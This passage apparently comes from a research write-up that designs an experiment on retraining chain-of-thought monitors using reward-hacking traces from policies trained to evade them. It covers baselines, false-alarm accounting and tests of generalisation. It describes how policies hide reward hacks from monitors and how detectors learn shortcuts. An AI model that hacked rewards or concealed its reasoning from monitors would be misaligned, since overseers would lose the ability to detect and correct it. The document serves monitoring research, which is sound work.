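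A detector trained on matched examples can still learn shortcuts. *U-Space* (2026) used 70 pairs of reward-hacking and matched responses to the same tasks to find a difference in the models' internal states. The method worked least well on hacks that read like ordinary text, so it had partly learned to recognise strange text. Evasion training tends to produce traces that don't look strange.

A policy might write slightly longer traces when it hacks than when it works honestly. Trace length would then help a monitor detect hacking by that policy, but a policy from another training run could write shorter traces when it hacks. Only a test on separate runs can show whether what the monitor learned applies beyond the policies it was trained on.

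### An experiment that would answer the question

Yan and colleagues note that most earlier work tried to make reasoning traces more informative, and comparatively little tried to improve the monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, for example, retrained the hiding checkpoint and kept the monitor fixed. The missing experiment would keep the evader fixed, retrain the monitor on its traces, and then test the monitor on new evaders.

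#### Policies and labels

The coding task by Anwar and colleagues is a good starting point because its held-out test already provides a label that does not depend on the trace. A small extra reward makes the policy keep its reasoning and its program in separate sections, so a monitor can read the reasoning alone. Adding more held-out tests per problem and checking the code would reduce wrong labels, and a separate label could mark failed attempts to cheat.

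The experiment needs many training runs because chance strongly affects each one. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems and found that a model's initial tendency to hack was not enough to predict when hacking would rise sharply, because the training settings and random variation also mattered. A reasonable design would use three tasks and three target monitors (A, B and C in the table) from different model families.

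| Use | Tasks | Target monitors | Seeds for each combination | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the new monitor | Coding, mathematics | A, B | 3 | 12 |
| Test on new seeds | Coding, mathematics | A, B | 1 new | 4 |
| Test on a new target monitor | Coding, mathematics | C | 4 new | 8 |
| Test on a new task | Lean | A, B | 4 new | 8 |
| Test with both new | Lean | C | 4 new | 4 |

All the test problems should be new as well. Another 12 runs without a monitor penalty, four for each task, would provide ordinary hacks for comparison, bringing the total to 48. The runs in *SimHack* averaged about 28 GPU hours, so 48 of similar size would take about 1,300. Some runs would end in honest work or collapse. The researchers would have to report these rather than quietly replace them, since choosing only the best evaders would change what the test measures.

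#### Monitors to compare

Comparing the new monitor only with an untrained one would not show that evasion-trained traces are useful, because almost any relevant training might help. The researchers should train copies of the same base model on equal numbers of examples:

- **Prompted hacks**, which are cheap and usually explicit.
- **Hacks from runs without a monitor penalty**, which may be silent but are not adapted to a monitor.
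- **Evasion-trained hacks**, with honest attempts by the same policies at the same problems as negative examples.
- **Evasion-trained hacks with shuffled labels**, mixed up within each problem and policy. If this copy also improves, something other than evidence of hacking explains the gain.

Another copy should receive the problem without the trace, to show how much a monitor can infer from the problem alone. The base model should come from a fourth family, so that it is less likely to start with the target monitors' mistakes.

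#### Counting false alarms

The researchers should set every monitor's threshold to the same false-positive rate on honest traces, because g-mean² can improve while the alarms become less useful. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 attempts contain a hidden hack and that retraining has this effect:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 10% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| g-mean² | 0.099 | 0.380 |
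| Hacks caught | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 99 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9.2% | 7.5% |

After training, the monitor's g-mean² almost quadruples, but its alarms are slightly less likely to be correct. Lowering the old monitor's threshold might have produced the same result without training.

The honest traces should come from several sources. Honest traces from the evaders show whether the monitor flags their style rather than misbehaviour. Traces from ordinary models show how often it would raise false alarms in normal use, and long agent runs show whether it flags every step that lacks an explanation.

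The number of training runs matters more than the number of traces. If recall on evaders from four new training runs is 10%, 20%, 70% and 80%, the average is 45% with a standard error of about 18 percentage points, even if each figure is based on thousands of traces. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty when comparing monitors by testing every monitor on the same runs and comparing the results run by run.

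#### A new evader for the new monitor

These tests don't include a policy that adapts to the monitor, so in the last stage the researchers would train new policies against the retrained monitor and, for comparison, against the untrained one. The main measure should be undetected hacks as a share of all attempts, because recall can be misleading if the policy changes how often it hacks. For example, a monitor that leads a policy to work honestly has succeeded even if it misses most of the few hacks that remain. The researchers also need to measure the share of honest, correct programs, since a policy that submits nothing has no undetected hacks.

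The researchers could also use the monitor to discard suspicious attempts instead of penalising them. When Wong and colleagues did this with probes, the policies stopped shifting their internal states to evade the probes, although some still learned hacks that the probes had missed from the start. Discarding attempts did not have this benefit with their language-model judges, so it may not help with a reasoning monitor.

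#### What each view predicts

In the table, a gain means higher recall at the same false-positive rate than the copy trained on ordinary hacks from reinforcement learning.

| Test | Hard-test view | Blind-spot view | Other-uses view |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Clear gain | Gain only if the runs hide in similar ways | Little or no gain |
| New target monitor | Most of the gain remains | Most of the gain disappears | Little or no gain |
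| New task | Some of the gain remains | No gain | Little or no gain |
| New evaders trained against the retrained monitor | Fewer undetected hacks | About as many undetected hacks | About as many undetected hacks |
| Same labels used for a monitor of programs or internal states | Gain similar to that from reasoning | Gain depends on whether the new evaders resemble the old ones | Much larger gain than from reasoning |

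A monitor's failure on new seeds would fit both the blind-spot view and the other-uses view. To tell them apart, the researchers could have each policy write several programs from the same finished trace, as described earlier, and check whether the traces predict which programs will be hacks. If they do, the monitor has failed to learn a general way of using the evidence in them. If they don't, no reasoning monitor could have passed, because the traces are uninformative.

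Researchers could try a much smaller version first. *Monitorability Is Trainable* trained three policies against a monitor, including the hiding checkpoint. If the other two also hid their hacks and the checkpoints still exist, researchers could train a monitor on two of the policies, test it on the third, and repeat this for each policy. Three runs could not establish that training on such traces works in general, but failure on all three would be strong evidence against the hope, under the hard-test view, that such training helps.
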